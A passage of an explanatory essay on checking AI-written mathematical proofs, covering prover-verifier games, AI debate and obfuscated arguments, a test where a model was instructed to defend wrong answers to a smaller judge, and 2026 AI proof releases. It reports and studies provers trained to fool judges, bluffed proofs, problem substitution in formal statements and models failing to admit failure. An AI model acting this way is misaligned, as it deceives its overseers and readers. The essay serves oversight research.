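The researchers then collected nearly 16,000 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a prover only for correct answers made its solutions hard to follow, and OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as judging less optimised solutions. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, people judged them as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. Training the prover to write solutions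 that a small model could check also helped people check them, which is some evidence that small models can stand in for human judges.

The human evidence about deception is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month. They got worse at judging sneaky solutions as the rounds went on, but learning or fatigue could have affected the results. The main study didn't include sneaky solutions, so it measured how well hurried people judge a prover trained to be clear, while soundness depends on how well they judge one trained to fool them. The result therefore doesn't conflict with that of Wen and colleagues.

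This experiment also differs from a game with proofs because a program marked each solution as correct if its final answer was right. A helpful solution that reduced 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s would have counted as correct. To play the game with proofs, a developer would need labels for the arguments themselves, at least during training.

The game also produced a less accurate prover than training only for correct answers did, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the game achieved half the improvement of answer-only training. A developer who cares mainly about capability therefore has a reason not to use the game.

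### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could write up the solution. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for correct answers, then froze it. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a smaller judge could check it, while keeping the same final answer. A sneaky version of the translator learned to argue convincingly for wrong answers. The experiments again used school word problems and small, older models. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

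| Model | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. That follows almost directly from the design, which rewards the translator for keeping the answer. It is harder to show that the translations are easier to check, and Kim and Lee didn't test this with people. The 22.3% also comes from their own modified version of the ordinary game, so it probably overstates the usual tax. By their account, Kirchner and colleagues' prover reached about 60%, compared with 80% for training on answers alone. They add that the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may have hurt it as much as the combined objective did.

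Their sample outputs give some reason for doubt. In one problem, people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After the last round, the faithful translator writes that yesterday's number was 42, calculates 3 × 42 = 126 for today, and gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two steps and the answer 126. The faithful text is shorter than before, but it has lost the step that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. A judge that adds 42 and 126 itself can still tell which answer is right. This is only one example, but in a proof the missing step could be the whole difficulty.

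The translator also has to keep the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of the total. Kim and Lee tried to discourage persuasive explanations of these answers by lowering the reward as an above-average explanation became more convincing. However, a below-average explanation got −2, which is lower than any above-average explanation could get with four attempts per solution. The reward therefore still favoured fairly convincing explanations of wrong answers. This kind of translation could make a clumsy, flawed proof more convincing.

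### Debate over a long proof

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two models argue about a claim in front of a judge who couldn't assess it alone. In the earlier example of a proof with 1,024 lemmas, the prover divides the proof into halves and claims that all the lemmas in each half are true. The opponent picks the half it says contains a mistake, and the prover divides that half again. After ten rounds only one lemma is left, and the judge checks it.

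If one lemma is false and the opponent knows which, it can lead the judge there. If every lemma is true, the opponent has nothing to find. Doubling the length of the proof adds only one round, so a proof with a million lemmas needs about 20 rounds. As Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe the original theorem, a judge with a modest amount of time can use debate to settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. ("Modest" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

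The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge's verdict on the last lemma is right. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as correct by definition, whereas their own model allows for human mistakes.

Debate can make a judge's systematic errors more damaging than random checking would. Suppose all 1,024 lemmas in a proof are true, but the judge would wrongly reject ten of them. If the judge checked one lemma at random, it would reject the proof about 1% of the time. In a debate, a dishonest opponent that knows the judge's weaknesses can steer the judge to one of those ten and win every time. A dishonest prover can likewise make its false step one that the judge would wrongly accept. Debate greatly reduces how much the judge has to read, but its guarantee depends on the judge being right about whichever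 step the debaters choose.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found and fixed several tricks, such as a dishonest debater using an ambiguous phrase and deciding later what it had meant. For AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy about it later. But they had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a few steps are wrong and both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the faulty steps.

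They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that was chosen to be very hard to factor. In a slightly tightened version of their example, a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and offers two lemmas. The first is that it has no prime factor up to some number *X*, and the second is that it has none between *X* and its square root. Together the lemmas would prove the claim, because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The opponent can show with a standard test that the number is composite, so it knows that one lemma is false. But if it could tell which one for any *X*, it could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range.

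The opponent could present its own proof, based on the test. The dishonest debater can then reply that this proof must also contain a mistake somewhere, though it can't say where. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, since the two arguments look so different, but they found physics arguments where the difference was much harder to see. They also give a recipe for defending an answer. The debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. It then argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the argument soon contains several false claims, and the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

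If the false lemma in the long proof is hidden in this way, the opponent can only report that each lemma has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one. Whichever lemma it picks, the judge will almost certainly find that lemma true. If the judge then accepts the proof, the protocol isn't sound. If the judge instead rejects every proof that the opponent says contains a flaw it can't find, the protocol isn't complete, because a dishonest opponent can say that about any long, correct proof.

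If a claimed theorem is false, the opponent may have a counterexample, which can refute it without anyone finding the bad lemma. This doesn't help when the theorem is true but the proof is flawed, or when the only known refutation is as long as the proof. Subtle flaws can stay hidden for a long time even from people looking for them, as the flaw in Kempe's proof did for 11 years.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, we can essentially trust only claims that the debaters could verify with their own resources. In their complexity-theory analogy, the class of claims shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which roughly contains claims with a written proof that an efficient, randomised program can check. A developer might then do about as well by having the debaters write everything out and running a trained checker over it.

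### What later debate theorems prove

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and others introduced in 2024, the prover has to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent can then point to a bad step, and the judge needs to make only a few judgements. An honest debater with limited computing power can always win this game, because no part of the argument is hidden.

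*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of an argument that people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when a version that another AI system can judge is short. For example, a specialist's 20-page proof might become enormous if every step had to make sense to an undergraduate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to splitting arguments into parts, but made the opponent an estimator, which gives each of the prover's lemmas a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a lemma and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover splits that lemma further, and the process repeats until the question is simple enough for a person to judge.

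In the RSA-2048 example, if *X* is chosen so that either lemma is equally likely to be the false one, the estimator can give each a probability of 50%. To defend its argument, the dishonest prover must identify the lemma whose probability is too low. It doesn't know which one that is either, so it picks the wrong one half the time and gains nothing on average. A flaw that neither side can find therefore helps the estimator, whereas under the earlier rules it helped the dishonest prover.

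Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove soundness for this protocol by showing that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the prover uses obfuscated arguments, with computing power not much greater than the prover's. They also prove a completeness result: an honest prover can always win if it can split the problem into solvable parts in a stable way, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

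Their main results cover yes-or-no problems where a correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that can be checked in limited time with access to human judgement, which counts as correct by definition. In the soundness argument, the estimator can also adapt to a prover whose strategy is already fixed. The July 2026 revision defines stability by the probability that each part is true, taken alone. An earlier version used the probability of a part given other parts, which led to an error in the main theorem that three authors found and fixed.

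Long proofs look like a bad case for stability. If an estimator gives each of 1,024 lemmas a probability of 99.99%, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 90%. At 99.9% each, it is only 36%. An estimator could make a correct proof seem more likely wrong than right by lowering every probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the prover couldn't point to any one number as clearly unreasonable.

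Redundancy makes an argument less sensitive to small changes in the estimator's probabilities. If a prover has three independent proofs of a theorem, each with an estimated 90% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 99.9%. If each estimate falls to 85%, that chance is still 99.7%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about software, where good test coverage can show that code works even if no single test is decisive. But mathematicians don't usually prove a theorem three times, and the proofs might share a mistaken lemma.

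If the prover has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as the safe choice, since the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones. For a developer worried about bluffing, rejecting both is better than accepting both. But the protocol could also reject many of the long, delicate proofs that a weak judge most needs help with.

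### A prover told to deceive

Most of these results are theorems or come from older models. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a small test with newer ones. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, so the test concerns short answers. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the correct answer and instructions to defend a wrong one. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a smaller model and didn't know about the deception. It could accept the argument, reject it, or challenge its weakest part, for up to 12 rounds.

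The judge accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, or 6.1%. In another version, the experimenters also told the prover that the judge was a smaller model and instructed the prover to keep up a convincing defence. The judge then accepted 18 wrong answers, or 9.1%. The difference could easily be due to chance.

These rates cover two fixed sets of instructions and a prover with no training against this judge, so they don't bound what the best dishonest prover could achieve. A low initial rate gives little protection because training could build on even rare successes.

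A low false acceptance rate also means little without the true acceptance rate, because a judge that rejected everything would never be fooled. In ordinary runs with the same two models, where the prover tried to answer correctly, the judge accepted 66.9% of correct initial answers without a change. It also accepted 7 of the 47 wrong ones (14.9%). This rate was higher than in either deception test, perhaps because the prover's unintentional mistakes were on the hardest questions, while the tests included easy ones.

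Zhang and colleagues also tested the same judge on 513 harder multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where it failed to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. It accepted 32.1% of wrong initial answers and only 25.0% of correct ones. The difference may be chance, but if it is real, then under the two-kind model, training for this judge's approval would make the prover worse. In a stronger pair, with GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, the judge accepted 73.5% of correct answers but also 36.9% of wrong ones, even though the prover wasn't trying to deceive it.

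### Rejecting a flawed argument for the right reason

All these experiments gave the judge credit for a correct verdict regardless of its reason. A judge might reject a flawed proof because it contains a particular phrase, or because the judge wrongly finds an error in a correct step. Such a judge may appear accurate until a prover changes its style.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions and arguments, with notes on the errors in the flawed ones. Models judged whether each solution was correct or flawed and named any error they found. Another model then decided whether that error was the one in the notes. The table gives the best scores, which may come from different models. F1 combines the share of correct solutions that the judge recognised with the share of its "correct" verdicts that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

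| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Flawed items where the judge named the right error |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.872 | 87.4% |
| Science | 0.799 | 69.1% |
| Medicine | 0.937 | 80.4% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.970 | 76.8% |
| Flawed arguments with the right verdict on the program | not measured | 40.1% |

The mathematics result is fairly reassuring, though the sample is small (95 correct and 95 flawed solutions). The best judge usually rejected flawed solutions for the right reason, and the models tested were from 2025. Judges' reasons are worth checking separately because, on the science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at identifying what was wrong with them.

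The mathematics set, though, consists of worked solutions to questions with definite answers, and the flaws in such sets are generally serious enough to make the final answer wrong. A judge can therefore solve the problem independently, notice that the answers differ, and then look for the mistake. This doesn't test proof judging, because a problem that begins "prove that" has no final answer to compare.

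The last row of the table comes closer to a bluff about a true theorem. Each argument reached the right verdict on a program but incorrectly explained the program's flaw. The best model identified the fault in the argument only 40.1% of the time. Human experts matched the notes even less often, at 26.4%, so some of these faults may be open to interpretation. Recchia and colleagues reviewed the failures and found that both models and people often missed subtle errors when the argument reached the right conclusion.

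## What happened when AI proofs reached research mathematicians in 2026

In 2026, AI companies began publishing proofs of open problems, and research mathematicians had to decide which ones to believe. The provers were strong and the readers were experts, so this comes closer than the experiments above to the situation that worries oversight researchers. But there was no control group, and the companies chose which proofs to release. Outsiders also don't know how the companies trained the models, so when a proof turns out to be wrong, they can't tell whether training on a judge's approval made it persuasive or the model just made a mistake. The year's events can therefore show what kinds of error reach mathematicians and which checks catch them, but not how often training causes bluffing.

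### Ten proofs in August

In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems from specialists in different fields. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without expert review. The company initially thought one of its attempts was probably correct, then reassessed it after criticism from experts and other readers (Sienicki and Sienicki, *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, 2026).

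On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, in fields from coding theory to group theory. The model had also formalised the main results in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents the ten as a selection, and the company put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026) noticed that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution.

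Sienicki and Sienicki went through 18 assessments of these results and found no confirmed, substantial error that remained unresolved in any main result. Their audit isn't independent, because they organised the reviews and contributed to some of them. The assessments also vary a lot in depth. One reviewer asked for minor revisions to the proof of an inequality about volumes. Another found no mistake in it but asked for major revisions, because they thought parts of the analysis were too compressed to check. So a theorem can have a Lean certificate while its informal proof is still hard for a specialist to verify.

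The audit also records a mistake by the reviewers. A proof about quantum games used the probability that an event does not occur, written with a bar over the event's symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to give the probability that the event does occur. In an early review, the reviewers then reported that the proof had a condition the wrong way round. Their objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and could even have supported a counterexample to it, but that formula wasn't in the manuscript. They withdrew the objection after checking the typeset page, where the step was correct.

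### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from a model it hadn't released. It called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to the news site Infobae.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two derived manuscripts used. The company also revised 14 others. Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected claims, while others clarified hypotheses or updated a citation.

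Reports differ on who found the sign error. One article by Infobae credits OpenAI, while the other, which draws on *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. OpenAI's own checks therefore either missed an error that outside readers caught almost immediately or were still under way after publication.

The three manuscripts were bluffs in the broad sense. OpenAI gave an honest general warning about the risk, but didn't say which of the unformalised proofs to distrust.

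The release kept changing after that first day. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 of the most prominent families and listed the two-dimensional area law, a result in quantum physics, as having no Lean proof on 11 October. Outside contributors released one before the end of the month, and *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) cites it. In late November, the newsletter Understanding AI reported 706 results in the release. The lower number may reflect a different way of counting, so it isn't evidence of further withdrawals.

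### Why the counts give no error rate

The 0.4% withdrawal rate, three manuscripts out of 722, counts only the fatal errors that somebody found within about a day, when hardly anyone could have read much of the release. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, said that just going through all the abstracts was overwhelming, and some of the manuscripts run to 170 pages or more. Errors can take years to find even in a single, famous paper, as Kempe's mistake did when it survived for 11 years.

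The three withdrawals also came from one mistake, so they count as three faulty manuscripts but only one separate error. The 14 revisions are hard to interpret too, because they could be anything from a repaired proof to a corrected citation.

Errors are probably concentrated in the unformalised results, which make up more than half of the total. Formalisation also seems uneven across subjects. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. An error rate for the whole release would therefore be a poor estimate of the rate among the manuscripts a particular specialist cares about.

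The release leaves out the model's failures, which is a more serious problem. OpenAI says there were thousands of other questions that the model didn't solve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model tries 4,000 problems, solves 300 and writes a flawed proof for each of the other 3,700. A final check passes all the correct proofs and 2% of the flawed ones. The company then publishes 374 proofs, of which 74, or about one in five, are wrong. If the model had tried only 1,000 problems and still solved 300, the same check would have passed 14 flawed proofs, and fewer than one in 20 published proofs would be wrong.

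So even someone who knew exactly how good the company's checks were couldn't work out the error rate. They would also need to know how many problems the model had tried and how often it had admitted failure instead of writing a flawed proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said OpenAI should publish the problems its model failed to solve. A week before the release, an independent panel of mathematicians had recommended that AI companies disclose which problems they attempted, which model they used and how much computing it took.

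Sutherland's informed guess is that most of the proofs are correct or fixable, and that some contain errors that may be serious. To measure the rate of fatal errors, mathematicians could pick unformalised manuscripts at random and pay specialists to referee them. If they chose 50 and found fatal errors in five, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 22%. That range is wide, and it wouldn't account for errors the referees overlooked, but it would tell us more than the withdrawals do.

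### When good writing stops being a signal

Writing 30 fluent pages of research mathematics used to require years of training. A referee could therefore infer from the prose alone that the author probably knew the field, and save the closest reading for the difficult steps. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, has warned that polished writing no longer signals competence.

Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, describes the same problem from the referee's side in an interview in *AI in math* (Vels, 2026). He says it is very tempting to trust well-written text, and that a manuscript can look entirely credible and still be wrong. Referees used to be able to concentrate on whether a paper was interesting because they relied on authors to take responsibility for its accuracy. If referees now have to make sure every paper is free of errors, they will have much more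 work to do, and it isn't clear that they will do it.

Buzzard had made a related point in July, when he told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text because a model, unlike a human colleague, has no reputation to lose by being wrong. The risk to their reputation discourages human authors from bluffing, since a mathematician who fools a referee with a bad proof will still lose standing if someone later finds the mistake. A prover trained only on a judge's verdicts receives no penalty for an error the judge misses.

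Mathematicians found some of the October manuscripts badly written, which complicates the idea that AI proofs win people over with good writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Some of the badly written manuscripts may well be correct, so a reader who judged proofs by their style could reject correct ones as well as accept incorrect ones, lowering the true acceptance rate and raising the false one.

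In June an international group of mathematicians, including Tao, published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. It asks researchers to state when and how they used AI, cite sources carefully and make sure that a human is ultimately responsible for each result, but it doesn't call for a ban on AI. It also asks universities, journals and funders for stricter guidelines, and governments for public alternatives to commercial AI systems.

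Making a person responsible for a proof would restore some of the penalty that Buzzard says is missing, if that person has a reputation to lose and has checked the proof. It wouldn't make the proof easier to check. A company that releases 722 manuscripts in a day can put its name to all of them, but no individual could have examined them the way a mathematician examines their own paper.

### A proof that nobody has read

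The Riemann Hypothesis is the 1859 conjecture that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line in the complex plane. If it were proved, mathematicians would know a great deal more about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He released a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines instead of a conventional paper. Reading the library at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

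The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, jointly certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

1. Volunteers compiled all 175,187 files of the library without errors.
2. They used two separate tools to compare the theorem that the library proves with Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis.
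3. They confirmed that the proof didn't rely on any extra unproved assumptions.
4. They exported the finished proof and ran it through separate proof checkers.

Proof checkers can have bugs, so the volunteers used several independently written ones. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo later repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. The library also contains a proof of a generalised version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions, but the joint statement certifies only the classical version.

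None of this required anyone to find the argument convincing. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, pointed out that no human fully understands it yet, and Alpöge has acknowledged that he doesn't understand all of the mathematics himself. Claude's attempt to write the proof in ordinary language was apparently no help. Alpöge called the result "slop", according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. (Newspapers repeated his figure of 250,000 pages for that attempt, but he later apologised for a joke about the number, so it is best ignored.)

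This proof is almost impossible to read and, as far as anyone can tell, correct, which makes it close to the opposite of a bluff, a wrong proof that is easy to accept. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a draft of an unassisted human proof, about 900 pages long, with other mathematicians. They were still working through it when Lean's checkers had finished checking the 17 million lines. The comparison is rough, since Masullo hadn't finished writing, but it shows how little the length of a proof matters once a program can check it.

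The result is almost no evidence about whether Claude would bluff, because persuasion couldn't have helped it get a bad step past Lean's kernel. The same model might have behaved quite differently if a person or another model had judged an informal version of the proof.

It also fits awkwardly with the Leiden Declaration. Alpöge has put his name to the proof, which in one sense satisfies the request for a responsible human, but he can't vouch for each step from his own understanding and relies on the same checkers as everyone else. Those checks seem good enough to establish that the theorem is true, but they don't provide the other things mathematicians want from a proof, such as methods they can use elsewhere. People who think trained readers must be able to understand a proof would say that the work of proving the hypothesis isn't finished.

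The Clay Institute hadn't decided by December whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The rules require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, even though machines have already checked the theorem.

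### Whether Lean checked the right theorem

Lean's kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms, but a person still has to decide whether the statement expresses the intended claim.

Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. For example, 3 − 5 = 0. The claim that *a* − *b* is never negative is therefore a theorem about Lean's natural numbers. A reader who didn't know this convention would think Lean had certified something false, since 3 − 5 is −2 in ordinary arithmetic.

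The Riemann Hypothesis is close to the safest possible case. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, more than a year before the proof appeared. The statement is short, it has been public since then, and neither Alpöge nor Claude chose its wording. The volunteers only had to establish that the library proves that statement.

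When the prover also writes the formal statement, it can change the problem. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, calls it a particularly insidious bug when a model rewrites a problem into an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent, because sometimes they aren't. This problem substitution amounts to a bluff in the statement instead of the proof, and Lean doesn't catch it because the proof of the easier theorem is valid. The Meituan team's checks for altered theorems, mentioned earlier, address the same weakness.

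The October release contains mismatches, disclosed by OpenAI, between titles and Lean proofs. One family has a title about recovering the geometry inside an object from measurements on part of its boundary. According to the references in *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem*, the Lean proof listed for that family establishes a different result, about when such measurements fail to determine how well a material conducts. Readers of the scope note will learn this, but anyone who sees only that the family has a formalisation will believe that Lean has checked the result in the title.

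Another case involves mutually unbiased bases, which are sets of quantum measurements where knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of any other. The main claim is that the maximum number in dimension six is exactly three. Lean has checked only that there are at most five. The step from five to three relies on a computation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, with margins of error derived by hand in the manuscript.

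In Xie's survey, 19 of the 38 families were labelled as having a formalised headline result, and five had only a companion result formalised. Xie relied on AI readings of the manuscripts and didn't compile any of the Lean code, so these numbers are provisional. Still, they are a reason to check what each formal proof covers before accepting a claim like "42% formalised".

Mathematicians who want to build on the release have started to do this checking themselves. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) uses several of OpenAI's results about infinite groups. It separates the results that Lean has verified from those it hasn't, and its authors independently checked the proofs in one of the manuscripts. Their main theorem also has a Lean proof, but that proof copies some central definitions word for word from OpenAI's files. If one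 of those definitions were subtly wrong, both formal proofs would contain the same mistake, and rerunning Lean wouldn't reveal it.

### The counterexample to Connes's conjecture

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between the theorem that Lean checked, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement that a company advertises. One of the August results, a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes, shows why all three matter.

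Mathematicians can build an algebra of operators, called the group von Neumann algebra, from any group. Different groups can have the same algebra. For example, the four hours of a four-hour clock and the four settings of a pair of on–off switches form different groups, because moving the clock forward one hour takes four repetitions to return to the start, while flipping any combination of switches twice returns them to their original settings. But they have the same algebra, because the algebra of a finite commutative group depends only on the number of elements. Connes conjectured that two different groups can't have the same algebra if they are infinite and have two technical properties that make them far more rigid.

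OpenAI's model constructed an infinite family of such groups that are all different but share one algebra. In the basic pair, one group has elements that take four repetitions to return to the start and the other doesn't, which is similar to the difference between the clock and the switches.

The audit contains only one assessment of OpenAI's counterexample, which found the main construction sound. Stronger evidence comes from *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026), which independently refutes the conjecture with a different pair of groups. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement, and describes the company's construction without objecting to it. Reviving the conjecture would therefore require finding a fault in both counterexamples.

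The two aren't fully independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, did much of the work of finding Zhou's construction, and both rely on the same general principle. Zhou checked only selected parts in Lean. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formal mathematics, lists a conditional formalisation of Zhou's result, which assumes some of the ingredients without proving them. Zhou's pair also doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim about an infinite family, which rests on the company's own proof and its Lean version.

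On this evidence, the conjecture as Connes originally stated it is false. Reference works have begun to treat it as false, including Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*. An encyclopedia entry shows that a result has become known but does not establish that anyone has checked it.

But two conjectures now share the name "Connes's rigidity conjecture", and Lean can't settle which deserves it. Zhou explains that specialists had come to regard the original, from the 1980s, as too broad, and that a narrower version covers only the groups that inspired it, called higher rank lattices. Neither counterexample is one of these, so the narrower conjecture remains open. A headline announcing that AI has disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture is accurate about the original, but a specialist who cares mainly about lattices could reasonably reply that the more interesting question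 is still unanswered.

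## What a bluffed proof shows about a model's honesty

The three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew in October contained a sign error, but we don't know whether the model that wrote them could have found it. The manuscripts are bluffs either way, and a bluff can have three quite different explanations.

In a *blind* bluff, the model can't detect the gap, and would call the bad step sound even if asked about that step alone. Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem was presumably a human example, and nobody thinks Kempe was lying. In an *unchecked* bluff, the model could detect the gap if asked, but nothing prompted it to check while it was writing. Only a *concealed* bluff is a lie, because the model represents the gap as it writes and produces text that hides it.

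A high rate of bluffing doesn't favour any of these explanations. Training on a judge's approval can make persuasive bluffs more common on problems the prover can't solve, whether or not anything in the model represents the flaw. Researchers therefore need tests for which the explanations predict different results. The table lists four. (A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its final answer.)

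| Test | Blind | Unchecked | Concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model grades its own proof in a fresh context | Misses the flaw | Finds it | Finds it, unless it defends the proof there too |
| The model states its confidence in the proof | High | High until it checks | High, though its internal confidence is low |
| Someone reads the reasoning trace | No mention of the gap | No mention of the gap | May mention the gap |
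| Training or instructions encourage honesty | Little change | More admissions, but a neutral request to check works as well | More admissions than a neutral request produces |

### How often models admit failure

Models in early 2025 admitted failure in less than 7% of the incorrect solutions that Dekoninck and colleagues examined, and nearly all of those admissions came from o3. Even o3 more often wrote an incorrect proof than admitted that it was stuck. But the models were prompted to produce full solutions, so these figures don't show what they would have done if told they could give up.

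*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent mathematics papers. The model was instructed that an honest verdict of "unresolved" was acceptable and that a claimed proof with a gap was far worse. It returned "unresolved" for 118 conjectures. A stronger version, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, then tried those 118 and left 92 unresolved. GPT-6 Astra Pro tried the remaining 92 and left 75 unresolved.

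No experts checked the 125 claimed proofs and counterexamples, so we don't know how many of the attempts failed. But in the first round, the model admitted failure in at least 59% of its failed attempts, up from 7%. Even if all 82 of its claims in that round were wrong, it admitted failure in the other 118 of 200 attempts.

The cause of the change is harder to establish because the models, problems and instructions all differed, and Jenne and colleagues didn't run a version without the sentence about honesty. The prompts for the later rounds omitted that sentence and told the model not to stop when one approach failed, yet the share of "unresolved" verdicts rose. Newer models may not need the sentence to give that verdict. But the share could also have risen because the later rounds included only conjectures that a model had already failed to resolve, and the prompt included the earlier "unresolved"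 attempt as an example.

A model can candidly give an "unresolved" verdict on the conjecture and still bluff about its partial progress. Responses with this verdict typically included five to eight statements with proofs, and Jenne and colleagues write that these responses give the impression of having almost reached a resolution. In one response from the last round, the model reported that a central inequality from the previous attempt was false.

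Willingness to abstain varies a lot between models even on simpler tasks. *TREAT* (2026) asked models to name the theorem behind a mathematical statement or answer "none". GPT-5.4 Pro named a theorem for 789 items and was wrong on 21.7% of them, while Qwen3 Coder 480B named one for only 480 and was wrong on 5.0%. Qwen therefore gave about 24 wrong theorems, compared with about 171 for GPT-5.4 Pro, but it also gave about 130 fewer exact answers.

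### Rewarding an admission

Training can change how often a model admits failure. Suppose that after a failed attempt, the model gets a reward of *a* for admitting it. If it bluffs instead, it gets 1 if the judge accepts the proof, which happens with probability *q*, and 0 otherwise. The average reward for bluffing is then *q*, so bluffing is the better strategy when *q* is greater than *a*. If admissions get no reward, bluffing is better whenever there is any chance of fooling the judge.

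The obvious remedy is to raise *a* above *q*. Its effect on hard but solvable problems depends on whether the prover can tell its failed proofs from its good ones.

Take a prover that can't. It must either submit whatever it writes or give up. If it solves the problem with probability *p*, and the judge accepts correct proofs at a rate of *t*, submitting earns *pt* + (1 − *p*)*q* on average. This beats giving up when

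*p* > (*a* − *q*) / (*t* − *q*).

With *t* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.3, which are close to Gemma's rates in Grayzel's test, the thresholds are as follows.

| Reward for admitting failure | Submitting pays if the prover's chance of solving the problem is |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | anything, even zero |
| 0.4 | above 17% |
| 0.6 | above 50% |
| 0.8 | above 83% |

On a problem that this prover solves 40% of the time, 100 attempts produce 40 proofs and 60 bluffs. If admitting failure earns a reward of 0.4, the prover keeps submitting proofs. At 0.6, it gets more reward by giving up every time, which removes all 60 bluffs but also all 40 proofs. Training then has no correct proofs to reinforce, so the prover doesn't improve on that problem.

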